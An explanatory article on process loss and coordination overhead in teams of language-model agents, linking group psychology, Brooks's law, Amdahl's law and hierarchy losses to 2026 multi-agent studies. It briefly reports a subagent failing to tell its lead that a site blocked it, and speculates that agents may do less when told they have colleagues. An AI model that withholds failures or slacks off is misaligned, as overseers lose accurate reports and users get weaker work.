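# Coordination overhead and process loss in multi-agent language model systems

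## What is process loss, and how does the idea apply to teams of AI agents?

Process loss is the gap between what a group could achieve, given the abilities of its members, and what it does achieve. The term comes from the social psychology of the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists used it to describe committees, work crews and rope-pulling teams. Software developers now assemble teams of AI agents to write programs, search archives and answer research questions. These teams also often achieve less than their members' abilities would allow.

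### Agents and orchestrators

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and the companies that sell access to models generally charge by the token. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal somebody has given it. It might search a folder or run a test, read the result, and choose the next step, continuing until the goal appears to be met. The agent can use only what the model learned in training and what is in its context window, which holds a fixed maximum number of tokens.

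Long jobs fill an agent's context window, which is one reason to use several agents. In an orchestrator-worker team, one agent (the orchestrator, or lead) divides the task, assigns the parts to workers (or subagents), and combines their results. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, recommends starting with this arrangement for most uses.

Suppose a tennis club wants a program for booking its courts. The lead agent assigns the code that stores bookings to one worker, the booking rules (no double bookings, two hours at most) to another, and the web page to a third. Each worker has its own context window and returns its code with a short report, and the lead merges the three pieces. A handoff occurs whenever one agent passes a brief, a result or a fact to another. The briefs, reports and merging use tokens and time that a single agent writing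 the whole program would not need. This extra use is called coordination overhead, and it occurs even when the finished program is perfect.

Information can also be lost in handoffs. Suppose the storage worker discovers that the club's old records list courts by name, not by number. The page worker needs to know this, but the storage worker has to report it to the lead, and the lead has to notice that it matters and pass it on. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear or get summarised away after several such handoffs. Deeper hierarchies require more of them. If the lead directs three sub-leads, each with three workers, a fact needs four handoffs to get from a worker in one branch to a worker in another, compared with two in the flat team. If each handoff has a 90 per cent chance of preserving a detail, the detail arrives 81 per cent of the time in the flat team and 66 per cent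 of the time in the deeper one.

### Steiner's equation

The social psychologist Ivan Steiner complained in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (1966) that researchers had often failed to separate what groups accomplish from what they are able to accomplish. He proposed to treat a group's ability as a problem of its own. The theory that he completed in a 1972 book, *Group Process and Productivity*, rests on a subtraction, which Jorgensen (1973), in *Group Size*, a doctoral dissertation, used to predict test scores:

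actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Potential productivity depends on the demands of the task and on the knowledge, skills and tools members bring. Process loss is the productivity a team loses through faults in how its members use those resources. It includes coordination loss, which comes from combining contributions badly, and motivation loss, which comes from members contributing less than they could. If a worker writes correct booking rules but the lead merges an outdated copy, the team suffers a coordination loss. If the worker covers only half the cases and leaves the rest for a colleague, the team suffers a motivation loss, though it is unclear what motivation means for a machine.

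Groups can also gain from working together, as when one member's remark prompts an idea that another would never have had alone. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) recounts that Hackman and Morris added a term for process gains to the equation in 1975 for this reason. Coordination cannot produce a gain under this definition, because potential productivity already assumes the best possible combination of contributions. Any measured gap is the net of losses and gains, so a shortfall of 0.24 might be a loss of 0.30 offset by a gain of 0.06.

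To compute the potential, one needs a rule for combining contributions, and the rule depends on the task. In an additive task the contributions simply sum, as when people shovel snow. In a disjunctive task the group must settle on one answer, so its potential is that of its best member. A conjunctive task requires everybody to succeed. A party of roped climbers moves at the pace of the slowest, and the potential is that of the weakest member. The differences are large. Take five agents, each of which succeeds with probability 0.6, independently of the others:

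| Task type | Example with agents | Potential of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Each agent converts one of five files, and every file counts | 5 × 0.6 = 3 files on average |
| Disjunctive | All five look for the same bug, and one success is enough | 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99 |
| Conjunctive | Each agent writes one part of a program that needs all five parts | 0.6⁵ = 0.08 |

If the bug-hunting team finds the bug in 75 per cent of its runs, its process loss is 0.99 − 0.75 = 0.24. In about a quarter of runs, the team misses a bug that at least one member would have found working alone.

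This can happen when someone in the group has the right answer but the group does not choose it. For some problems, everybody recognises the correct solution once somebody has found it, which psychologists call a eureka effect. A bug whose repair makes a failing test pass is such a problem, but a choice among five plausible designs is not. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck cite a 1954 study by Torrance of three-man crews in the US Air Force. Crews failed to adopt the correct solution in one case out of ten when the pilot had it before the discussion, and in a third of cases when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had it.

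The conjunctive team, by contrast, would have only a 0.08 chance of producing a working program even with flawless coordination. To succeed nine times in ten, it would need workers that each succeed 98 per cent of the time. It can also raise its potential by assigning two agents to each part. If the lead can tell which attempt works, each part succeeds with probability 0.84 and the whole program with probability 0.42, for twice the labour. Most real projects mix the types in this way, with disjunctive attempts at the parts of a conjunctive whole.

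Steiner's task types determine how to calculate a group's potential, but they are a weaker guide to how groups will perform compared with individuals. In *The Task Space*, a study in *Management Science*, 1,231 people worked on 20 tasks, alone or in groups of three or six. Depending on the task and its complexity, groups performed between three times worse and 60 per cent better than the best individual working alone. Describing each task along 24 dimensions predicted the group advantage on new tasks significantly better than the traditional typologies did. A result from one kind of agent task is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both belong to the same Steiner type, such as disjunctive.

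### Ringelmann's ropes

The most famous measurements of process loss come from Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who recorded in the 1880s how well men push and pull loads. The location of his article was long a mystery, and until *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986), psychologists relied on a short German summary from 1927 by Walther Moede. Kravitz and Martin reported that comparing groups with individuals was only a secondary interest of Ringelmann's. According to Moede, pairs pulled at 93 per cent of the sum of their individual strengths, groups of three at 85 per cent and groups of eight at 49 per cent. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) gives the figures in kilograms as 63 for one man, 160 for three and 248 for eight, so eight men pulled almost four times as hard as one. The decline was less steep in another set of Ringelmann's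 results, which Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck reproduce. In that set, the average man managed 85.3 kg alone, 65.0 kg in a group of seven and 61.4 kg in a group of fourteen.

Steiner attributed the loss mainly to coordination. Men pull at slightly different moments and in slightly different directions, and every additional man has to synchronise with all the others. If each pair of men counts as one link, groups of two, three and eight have 1, 3 and 28 links. The total shortfall in Moede's figures, measured in units of one man's full pull, is 0.14, 0.45 and 4.08 for these groups, or about 0.15 per link in each case. The fit is close, but it rests on three data points and cannot rule out that men in larger groups pulled less hard.

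Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) tested this in *The Ringelmann Effect*, using a wooden frame with six pulling stations, angled footrests to prevent slipping, and a rope attached to an electronic strain gauge. In their first study, 102 male students in 17 groups of six pulled alone and in every group size up to six. Pairs reached 91 per cent of their individual average, groups of three 82 per cent and groups of six 78 per cent. This confirmed the drop, but it levelled off after the third person, whereas Moede's summary showed a steady decline.

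The second study used sham groups. The experimenters told a blindfolded student at the front of the rope that others were pulling behind him. These others were confederates who swayed the rope by an inch or two and made sounds of exertion but added no force. Because the student was pulling alone, any drop in his pull had to come from reduced effort rather than poor coordination. Students pulled at 90 per cent of their solo strength when they believed they had one partner, and at about 85 per cent when they believed they had two or more.

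Subtracting one study from the other gives a rough split between reduced effort and coordination. Groups of three lost 18 points. The sham groups lost 15 through reduced effort, which leaves about 3 for coordination. Groups of six lost 22 points, 14 from reduced effort and 8 from coordination. Latane and colleagues concluded that reduced effort, which they named social loafing, explained virtually all of the decline, but Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck cite the same experiment as evidence that the loss is largely due to coordination. The figures are more consistent with Latane and colleagues' conclusion for this apparatus. But the footrests and the taut rope removed many of the ways in which men on open ground get in each other's way, so Ringelmann's workers may well have lost more to coordination. Ingham and colleagues also cautioned against strictly comparing their two studies, because the procedures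 differed slightly. Latane and colleagues pointed out that students who were not pulling stood and watched, so a man who pulled alone had the largest audience, which may have spurred him on.

The sham group is easy to copy with language models. An experimenter can tell an agent in its instructions that three colleagues share the job, though none exist, and compare its work with what it does when told it is alone.

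### Three yardsticks

Whether a team shows process loss depends on the baseline, and studies of agent teams use different baselines under similar names. Steiner's baseline is the pooled potential of the members. Researchers who study people often estimate it with nominal groups, in which the same number of participants work separately and the experimenter combines their results. A second baseline is the best member working alone. A third, common in work on AI, is a single agent that receives the whole task with all its information and, in a fair test, the same token budget as the team.

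The bug-hunting team shows how much the verdict can depend on the baseline. At 0.75, the team falls 0.24 short of its pooled potential but beats its best member, since each agent alone reaches only 0.6. The comparison with a single agent that has everything depends on the budget. With one attempt, that agent also reaches 0.6, but with enough tokens for five independent attempts and a test that shows when the bug is gone, it could in principle reach 0.99. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck illustrate process loss with an invented case in which one person pulls 100 kg and a group of four pulls 105 kg. The group pulls 5 kg more than one person but 295 kg less than its potential of 400 kg.

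A team can also have no process loss and still do worse than a single agent. If each of the three workers on the tennis program independently gets its part right with probability 0.9, the chance that all three do so is 0.73. A team whose finished program works in 73 per cent of runs therefore has no process loss, because the lead has combined the parts as well as anyone could. A single agent that writes the whole program and succeeds in 80 per cent of runs is still the better choice. The team does worse because the work was divided, and Steiner's equation has no term for the effect of that decision.

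*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether groups appear to benefit from discussion depends on the baseline used. The study analysed 500 chats in which groups of people discussed the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Members' average score rose from 0.59 before the discussion to 0.71 afterwards. Although 64 per cent of the groups improved on their average member, only 18 per cent improved on their best member's initial answer, and 48 per cent did worse than that answer. Groups of three language models followed the same pattern in most line-ups. In mixed groups dominated by the open model gpt-oss-20b, 60 per cent beat their average member, but only 7 per cent beat their best.

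Tak and colleagues define process loss as the share of groups that end below their best initial member, which differs from the quantity Steiner defined. Their test is also harsh because they average the final score over all members. A group whose members never spoke or changed their answers would count as process loss unless they had all started with equal scores.

Two other studies use the single agent as their baseline. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), simulated teams of people and AI did no better than one agent working alone. The score for how well the evidence supported the final hypothesis was 0.28 for the single agent and between 0.18 and 0.19 for teams that included collaborators with distinct expertise. The three-person team performed worst, although it exchanged more messages than the smaller teams with one such expert.

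*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) isolates the losses from teamwork by using only tasks that a model can already solve alone. Even working in a calm, cooperative team lowered scores by 3.2 points for frontier models and 17 points for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The losses ranged from 2.4 points for GPT-6 Astra to 29 for gpt-oss-120b. Because this selection of tasks leaves almost no room for a team to do better than the individual, the figures don't measure the benefits of working together. They suggest that the losses shrink as models get stronger.

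### Where the analogy with people may break

Ingham and colleagues attributed the motivation loss to the fact that nobody could tell how hard each man in a group pulled, so each could ease off unnoticed. An agent doesn't get tired or work for pay, so it lacks the obvious reasons to save effort. It may still write a shorter answer or check fewer cases when its instructions mention colleagues, because its training text contains many examples of people behaving that way. In Steiner's accounting this would be a motivation loss, though that label describes the shortfall without explaining its cause.

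Agents are also far easier to measure than people. Ingham and colleagues had to randomise the order of pulls and schedule rests to keep fatigue and practice from distorting the comparison. An agent can start every trial from an identical state, alone or in a team, as many times as the budget permits. A developer can also fill every role with a copy of the strongest model, which a manager cannot do with the best engineer. No agent in such a team is permanently the weakest, and the part that fails is the one whose run happened to go wrong.

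A clean start also keeps subagents from learning to work together. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck argue that laboratory studies make human groups look worse than they are, because they put strangers together for one or two trials with no chance to learn to cooperate. A subagent that shuts down after returning its result is in a similar position on every task. Anthropic describes an alternative in which workers keep running across many assignments and build up knowledge of their area, which makes them more like an established team.

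The most serious difference is that copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so they are prone to the same mistakes. The 0.99 and the 0.08 both assume that agents fail independently. In the extreme case the five agents always succeed or fail together, and the potential is 0.6 for both the disjunctive and the conjunctive task. Shared weights therefore weaken a team that needs only one success, but they may help a team whose parts must all work. They also distort estimates of process loss that assume independence. If at least one of five copies working separately finds the bug in 80 per cent of cases, then the team that scores 0.75 has lost 0.05, not 0.24. Running the agents separately and counting successes, as with a nominal group, avoids this error.

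Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used a formula from survey statistics to express how much independent evidence a team contains. If the pairwise correlation between agents is ρ, N agents provide as much evidence as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Thirty agents are therefore equivalent to thirty independent agents when ρ is zero, and to nearly one as ρ approaches one. On a set of 724 difficult multiple-choice questions, ρ was about 0.97 for copies of a small open model before they communicated, so thirty copies provided as much evidence as about 1.03 independent agents. On arithmetic problems with free-form answers, the initial ρ was only 0.51.

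Measuring agreement overstates the problem somewhat, because two agents that are both right also agree. Yet when Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether answers were right or wrong, they again found a ceiling that extra copies could not raise. Of the changes they tested, only mixing models from different families raised it. Most of their models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the exact ceilings may not apply to the systems companies now deploy.

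## How do coordination costs grow as agents are added?

Every agent added to a team needs instructions, and its work has to fit with the other agents' work. This coordination overhead may grow in proportion to team size or much faster, depending mainly on which agents have to exchange information.

### Counting channels

If every agent in a team may have to coordinate with every other, each of the n agents has n − 1 possible partners. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts each pair twice, so the team has n(n − 1)/2 channels, one per pair. Two agents have 1 channel, four have 6, and sixteen have 120. Doubling the size of a large team roughly quadruples the number of channels.

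Frederick Brooks applied this formula to programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book of essays on managing software projects. He criticized managers' practice of estimating jobs in man-months, arguing that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without communicating, as in picking cotton. Programmers who join a project must first learn its technology, goals and plan, and this training takes about the same effort for each newcomer. If the people working on each part must also agree on details with the people working on every other part, the effort of coordinating rises with the number of pairs.

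Brooks's law, which he introduced as an outrageous oversimplification, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". He illustrates it with a job of twelve man-months that three people are supposed to finish in four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine man-months remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two carry on, which leaves seven man-months for five people in the final month. The team also has to divide the remaining work again and test for longer, and the program ends up about as late as if nobody had joined.

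Training a new team member is a smaller obstacle with agents than with people. An agent can read a brief in seconds, and no colleague has to spend a month teaching it, so adding one uses tokens more than time. But someone still has to divide the work on a half-finished program again, and the number of pairs of team members grows just as it does with people.

An orchestrator avoids most of these channels. Sixteen workers that communicate only with the orchestrator need 16 channels, compared with 120 if they all communicate with one another. But all 16 channels end at the orchestrator, so if each worker returns a 2,000-token report, the orchestrator has to read 32,000 tokens before combining the reports.

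The lead also needs information about what its workers can do. In *MonoScale*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) added specialised agents to a team whose lead had no experience with them. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as lead, the team's score on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools, fell from 0.558 with five agents to 0.491 with ten. Shao and colleagues attribute the decline to the lead sending tasks to the wrong agents. When they gave the lead practice tasks for each new agent, scores rose more steadily as the team grew.

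### An illustration of the best team size

As an invented example, suppose one agent needs 100 units of time for a job, n agents can divide the job perfectly, and every channel adds 0.1 units. A fully connected team finishes in 100/n + 0.1 · n(n − 1)/2 units. If the agents communicate only with a lead, the team finishes in 100/n + 0.1 · n units.

| Agents | Time if all deal with one another | Time if all deal only with a lead |
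|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.0 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 24.0 | 7.0 |
| 32 | 52.7 | 6.3 |

The fully connected team is fastest with 10 agents. An eleventh would save 0.9 units of working time but add 1.0 units of coordination time by opening ten new channels. Twenty agents are slower than five, and 45 are slightly slower than one. With a lead, the fastest team has about 32 agents and takes less than half as long as the fastest fully connected team.

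Halving the overhead of each communication channel raises the best size of the fully connected team only from 10 to 13, because that size grows roughly with the cube root of the factor by which the overhead falls. The team then needs 11.6 units, whereas a team with a lead can need as few as 6.3 even with the original overhead.

The assumptions that the work divides perfectly and that the lead never becomes a bottleneck both favour large teams in these numbers. Counting every channel's overhead against the whole team makes large teams look worse, since pairs of agents can communicate at the same time and some may never need to communicate.

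### How many channels do agents use?

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged messages and file access in 1,902 runs of programming teams made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which any agent could write to any other. In one task, each agent held a fragment of a shared specification. Teams of two, four and eight sent an average of 6.1, 28.5 and 71.3 messages per run. Messages increased about twelvefold from two agents to eight, while the number of channels between pairs of agents increased 28-fold.

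In the other task, agents owned consecutive steps of a processing chain, and the number of messages grew as team size to the power of 1.92, which is nearly quadratic. Much of the increase came from pairs of agents contacting each other for the first time, mostly early in the run. After that, most agents exchanged repeated messages with only a few partners.

In the first task, the specification had only four parts, so four agents in an eight-agent team held none. Those four sent 62 per cent of all messages. Destefanis and Aste explain that an agent without a part has to ask the others for everything.

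On a longer chain with sixteen steps, the number of messages stopped growing, at 47.0 per run for eight agents and 46.8 for sixteen. The larger teams had switched from messaging individual agents to broadcasting to everyone. Destefanis and Aste conclude that adding more agents no longer increases messaging overhead, but they count only the messages sent. A broadcast in a team of sixteen has fifteen recipients. If every recipient reads each message, the number of messages read rises from about 120 with eight agents to more than 500 with sixteen.

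In debates run by Bertalanič and Fortuna, each agent read all the others' answers before revising its own, so input tokens grew faster than the number of agents. With thirty agents answering difficult multiple-choice questions, debate used about 91,000 input tokens for each independent agent's worth of evidence, compared with 7,500 when agents revised their answers alone.

However, *DynaHMRC* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, found that total communication grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots, at least for the team sizes tested.

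Destefanis and Aste also told one agent in its prompt that it was the coordinator. Messages did not concentrate on that agent, and teams did not reliably succeed more often. A developer who wants the 16 channels of an orchestrator team therefore probably has to build software that routes work through the lead.

### Work that cannot be divided

Even free communication would not make large teams fast if some steps have to wait for others. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967 for machines with several processors. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel and the rest must run in sequence, n processors speed it up by a factor of

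S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

As n grows, p/n goes to zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). A job that is 95 per cent parallel can run at most 20 times faster. If half of the tennis club's program has to be written in a fixed order, a thousand agents would still need about half as much time as one agent.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared Amdahl's law with the performance of teams of one to five agents. Each team consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 and had to write twenty small functions. The task had a dependency chain of two functions in its highly parallel version, ten in its mixed version and sixteen in its highly serial version. For five agents, Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 respectively.

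In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions to agents before the run. Parallel tasks gained the most from extra agents, mixed tasks gained less and serial tasks gained almost nothing, as the law predicts. Speed-ups on the parallel tasks averaged 2.19, significantly below the predicted limit, although the results for Claude alone were not.

The formula does not set a strict upper limit on speed-up for these tasks. Amdahl's law assumes that all other processors are idle during the serial part, but here one agent could work through the chain while others wrote the independent functions. If all functions take equally long, two agents could finish the mixed task in half the time one agent needs, a speed-up of 2, while the formula allows only 1.33. The experiment therefore supports the ranking of the tasks better than the exact limits.

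In the second experiment, agents chose their own functions and negotiated by message. The typical team was slower than a single agent:

| Median | Work assigned in advance | Agents choose their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Delay from the slowest agent, in seconds per round | 2.64 | 1.42 |
| Token multiple minus speed-up | 0.02 | 1.17 |

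Conflicts explain much of the difference. Agents edited the same file at once, replaced functions that another agent had already written, or started on functions whose prerequisites did not exist yet. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned to round to three decimal places while another planned to round to two.

Self-organised teams also spent more rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. One Claude agent reported in thirteen consecutive rounds that it was still blocked. Idle agents could waste tokens even when work was assigned and nobody had to negotiate. On serial tasks, these teams used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and worked 1.13 times as fast.

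Letting agents choose their own work did help with stragglers, the slow agents that hold up everyone else. A fast agent could pick up an unclaimed function, while under fixed assignments the team had to wait for the agent assigned to it.

Mieczkowski and colleagues call the teams with assigned work centralised, but no lead agent planned the work, answered questions or merged results. The comparison therefore includes the benefit of a settled division of labour but not the overhead of having an orchestrator produce it. It may also overstate how well the self-organised teams did, because the researchers repeated runs that hit the time limit, and all 91 retries were for self-organised teams.

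### The price of hierarchy

When a lead has too many workers, a developer can add sub-leads. If 16 workers are split into four groups of four, each with a sub-lead that reports to the lead, the system needs 20 channels and no agent has more than five. But instructions and results then pass through an extra level.

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1967) used losses between levels of a hierarchy to explain why firms do not grow without limit. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person copied the previous person's version of a story or picture. In one, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people had redrawn it.

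In Williamson's model, a subordinate effectively carries out a fraction α of a superior's intentions. A firm with n levels, counting the top, passes instructions down n − 1 times, so a fraction αⁿ⁻¹ of the original intentions survives. If α is 0.9, a firm with four levels retains 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 of them.

If each manager has s subordinates, the bottom level has sⁿ⁻¹ workers and output is proportional to (αs)ⁿ⁻¹. With five subordinates per manager and α at 0.9, a four-level firm has 125 workers who produce as much as 91 perfectly directed ones. With a fifth level, the firm has 625 workers who produce as much as 410. Output per worker falls from 0.73 to 0.66 but wages do not fall, so beyond some point another level costs more than it earns. The loss occurs even if all subordinates share their superiors' goals, so the model is relevant to agents that have no reason to shirk.

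*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to chains of agents. If each handoff loses 3 per cent of the original intent, five handoffs lose 14 per cent and ten lose 26 per cent. The 3 per cent is an assumption, however, and measurements suggest that no single rate fits all handoffs.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed messages containing twelve facts through six agents in succession. A strong model preserved at least 97.3 per cent of the facts in every message format. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved between 61 and 82 per cent.

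The small model's losses followed Williamson's pattern when it wrote prose but not when it wrote JSON, a structured data format. In prose, with an instruction to keep every detail, 96 per cent of the facts survived the first handoff. Zeng measured 82 per cent after six handoffs, close to the 79 per cent that a constant rate of loss would leave. In JSON, 80 per cent survived the first handoff. About 75 per cent remained after six, far more than the 26 per cent that a constant rate would leave, because most of the loss occurred when the model first converted the message to JSON.

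Zeng's agents only had to pass facts on. Zeng cites another study in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages of delegation, and argues that accuracy collapses like this when each stage has to transform the content or the model is weak. An orchestrator's sub-leads transform content when they turn a broad instruction into narrower ones, so the near-perfect figures for copying are probably too optimistic for them.

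The surviving fraction also depends on the kind of instruction. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, a study of 215 departments staffed by people, found that control of results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, whereas control of how people work showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. If agents behave similarly, a test that the finished code must pass would survive delegation better than advice on how to write the code.

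The amount of information lost in subagents' reports to a lead agent can differ from the amount lost in the lead's instructions to them. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a lead that told a subagent to look up economic growth on the World Bank's website. The subagent received the instruction intact, but the site blocked automated access. The subagent did not report this, so the lead kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way.

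Williamson's multiplication also assumes that agents at each level see only what the level above passes on. If workers can open the user's original request in a shared file, they can recover details that a sub-lead left out, and the losses no longer have to compound.

### The Mythical Man-Month study

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for Brooks's effect in much larger teams. They had teams of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 24 and 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop, a library system and a birthday reminder. The agents used Kimi K2 and took the roles of product manager, architect, engineer and project manager. Task descriptions and role prompts stayed the same across team sizes.

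Total token use rose with team size. Tokens per agent fell and then rose, with a minimum at six agents for a cinema booking system and at about eight for the other seven applications. Repeating the analysis across three web frameworks gave similar results. Wu and colleagues call the region around eight agents "coordination-efficient" and the region beyond it "coordination-dominated".

Tokens per agent can fall simply because more agents share a fixed amount of work, so this result does not show that eight agents are the best team. Suppose a team uses 64 + n² thousand tokens in total, where n is the number of agents. One agent uses 65,000, eight use 128,000 (16,000 each), and sixteen use 320,000 (20,000 each). The average is lowest with eight agents, yet together they use almost twice as many tokens as one. The larger team is justified only if it produces better software or finishes sooner,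 and the scaling experiment reports neither software quality nor completion time.

Wu and colleagues did not measure coordination overhead separately either. They acknowledge that their token counts include both communication and the work itself. The rise beyond eight agents is consistent with growing coordination overhead, but duplicated work could also produce it.

The Surgical Team Model, a proposed remedy, is named after Brooks's idea of organising programmers like a surgical team, with a few specialists around a central figure. An orchestrator, called the coordinator, directs agents that specialise in areas such as architecture, coding or testing. It passes intermediate results to the agents that depend on them and lets independent parts of the work proceed in parallel. The specialist agents contact one another directly only when a particular dependency requires it, so the number of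 communication channels grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

Wu and colleagues tested this structure on five web applications, against MetaGPT, a framework that assigns agents roles from a software company, and Claude Code, which served as a single-agent baseline:

| Average | Surgical team | MetaGPT | Surgical team, second comparison | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions completed | 84% | 51% | 85.7% | 82.0% |
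| Model calls | 10 | 15 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Tokens | 7,637 | 1,896 | 7,437 | 7,280 |
| Time in seconds | 136 | 24 | 215 | 160 |

The surgical team completed far more than MetaGPT with fewer calls, but each call produced more text, so the team used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long.

The surgical team's lead of 3.7 points over Claude Code is too small to mean much, because the team's own score on the equipment-borrowing application was 78 per cent in one comparison and 100 per cent in the other. The token averages are also doubtful, since one entry lists 1,174 tokens for Claude Code on an application with 1,070 lines of working code, or about one token per line. More importantly, Wu and colleagues did not test the surgical team at different sizes, so the experiment does not show whether its structure lets a team grow beyond eight agents with less overhead.

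### What a team costs in tokens

According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a team of agents typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent does for an equivalent task. The company attributes the overhead to copying the same context to several agents, exchanging messages to coordinate, and summarising results for handoffs. If the brief for the tennis program is 5,000 tokens long, a lead and three workers who all need it use 20,000 tokens to read it before they write any code.

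Anthropic reported a higher multiple in a 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, but it was relative to chats. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as chats, and single agents used about 4 times as many. Multi-agent systems therefore used just under 4 times as many tokens as single agents, which is towards the lower end of the newer range.

Much of the token volume comes from agents rereading their accumulated context on each turn. In Destefanis and Aste's eight-agent teams with a shared specification, rereading used about 10.5 million tokens per run, most of the total. Providers can store and reuse this context, so the monetary cost is lower than the token volume suggests.

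Anthropic says that multi-agent teams often take longer overall than a single agent because they do so much more computation, and that their main advantage is thoroughness. In one of its experiments, with separate agents for planning, coding, testing and reviewing, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

On a fixed budget, this overhead leaves less room for each agent to reason. *PACE* (2026) expresses the tokens available for each call as

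(B − total scaffolding) / (K · T)

where B is the budget, K the number of agents and T the number of rounds. Scaffolding means system prompts, role descriptions and repeated message histories. Suppose the budget is 60,000 tokens and each agent needs 2,000 for scaffolding. A single agent answering once has 58,000 tokens left for reasoning. Five agents that communicate over three rounds have 50,000 left between them, or about 3,300 per call, and less still if their message histories grow from round to round.

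## When does a team of agents beat a single agent on the same budget?

Teams usually use more tokens than single agents, and extra tokens tend to improve results however an agent uses them. To test whether teamwork itself helps, researchers have to give the single agent the same budget. On equal budgets, teams gain most on work that splits into separate parts. They gain little, or do worse, when each step depends on the one before or when a single agent already does well.

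### What an equal budget means

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested single agents and teams with between 100 and 10,000 thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. With 1,000 thinking tokens, a team of debating agents answered 38.8 per cent of questions correctly on average, 3 points less than the 41.8 per cent a single agent reached with the same budget. With only 100 tokens, the single agent answered 29.0 per cent correctly, so comparing that score with the 1,000-token team's would favour the team by almost 10 points.

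Researchers can give the team and the single agent equal total tokens, thinking tokens, turns, money or time, and the choice can change which one does better. Agents that work in parallel look better when the budget is time than when it is tokens.

Setting the same token limit also doesn't ensure that a single agent and a team use the same number of tokens. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens on one set of questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 on average as a single agent and about 530 as a team whose members worked in sequence. The team still answered fewer questions correctly.

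### Questions that take several steps

Tran and Kiela used questions that require a chain of facts, such as the population of the town where the architect of a certain bridge was born. They tested four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open-weight models. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into ordered steps, workers carried them out in turn, and a final agent wrote the answer. Other teams worked on subtasks in parallel, took different roles, debated, or answered independently and let a judge choose. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

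| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Judge chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Most teams beat the single agent at a budget of 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because so small a budget produces no useful reasoning from either. The budget also excludes final answers, and every team member writes one, so the teams may have done some of their reasoning in text that did not count toward the budget.

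At 10,000 tokens, three of the teams came within a point of the single agent. Results for individual models also differed from the averages. On the harder set of questions, debate beat the single agent by 3 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro but lost by almost 6 with the larger open-weight model. The single agent is therefore a good default for such questions, but its lead is small when the budget is generous.

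Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages derived from the context cannot reveal more about the answer than the context does. An agent with the full context could always write the same messages to itself and continue from there, so its best possible error rate is at least as low as the team's.

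The theorem covers what an ideal agent could do, but real models overlook things in long or messy contexts. To test this, Tran and Kiela corrupted the context of one of the open-weight models. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team. At 70 per cent, the team was clearly ahead. But the single agent kept its lead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. Such sentences are closer than random tokens to what an agent finds in search results, so the experiment gives only limited support for using teams to cope with distracting material.

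The argument also assumes that C is fixed. If workers search the web or run tests, they obtain information that the single agent did not start with. A single agent can do the same, but it needs enough turns and room in its context window.

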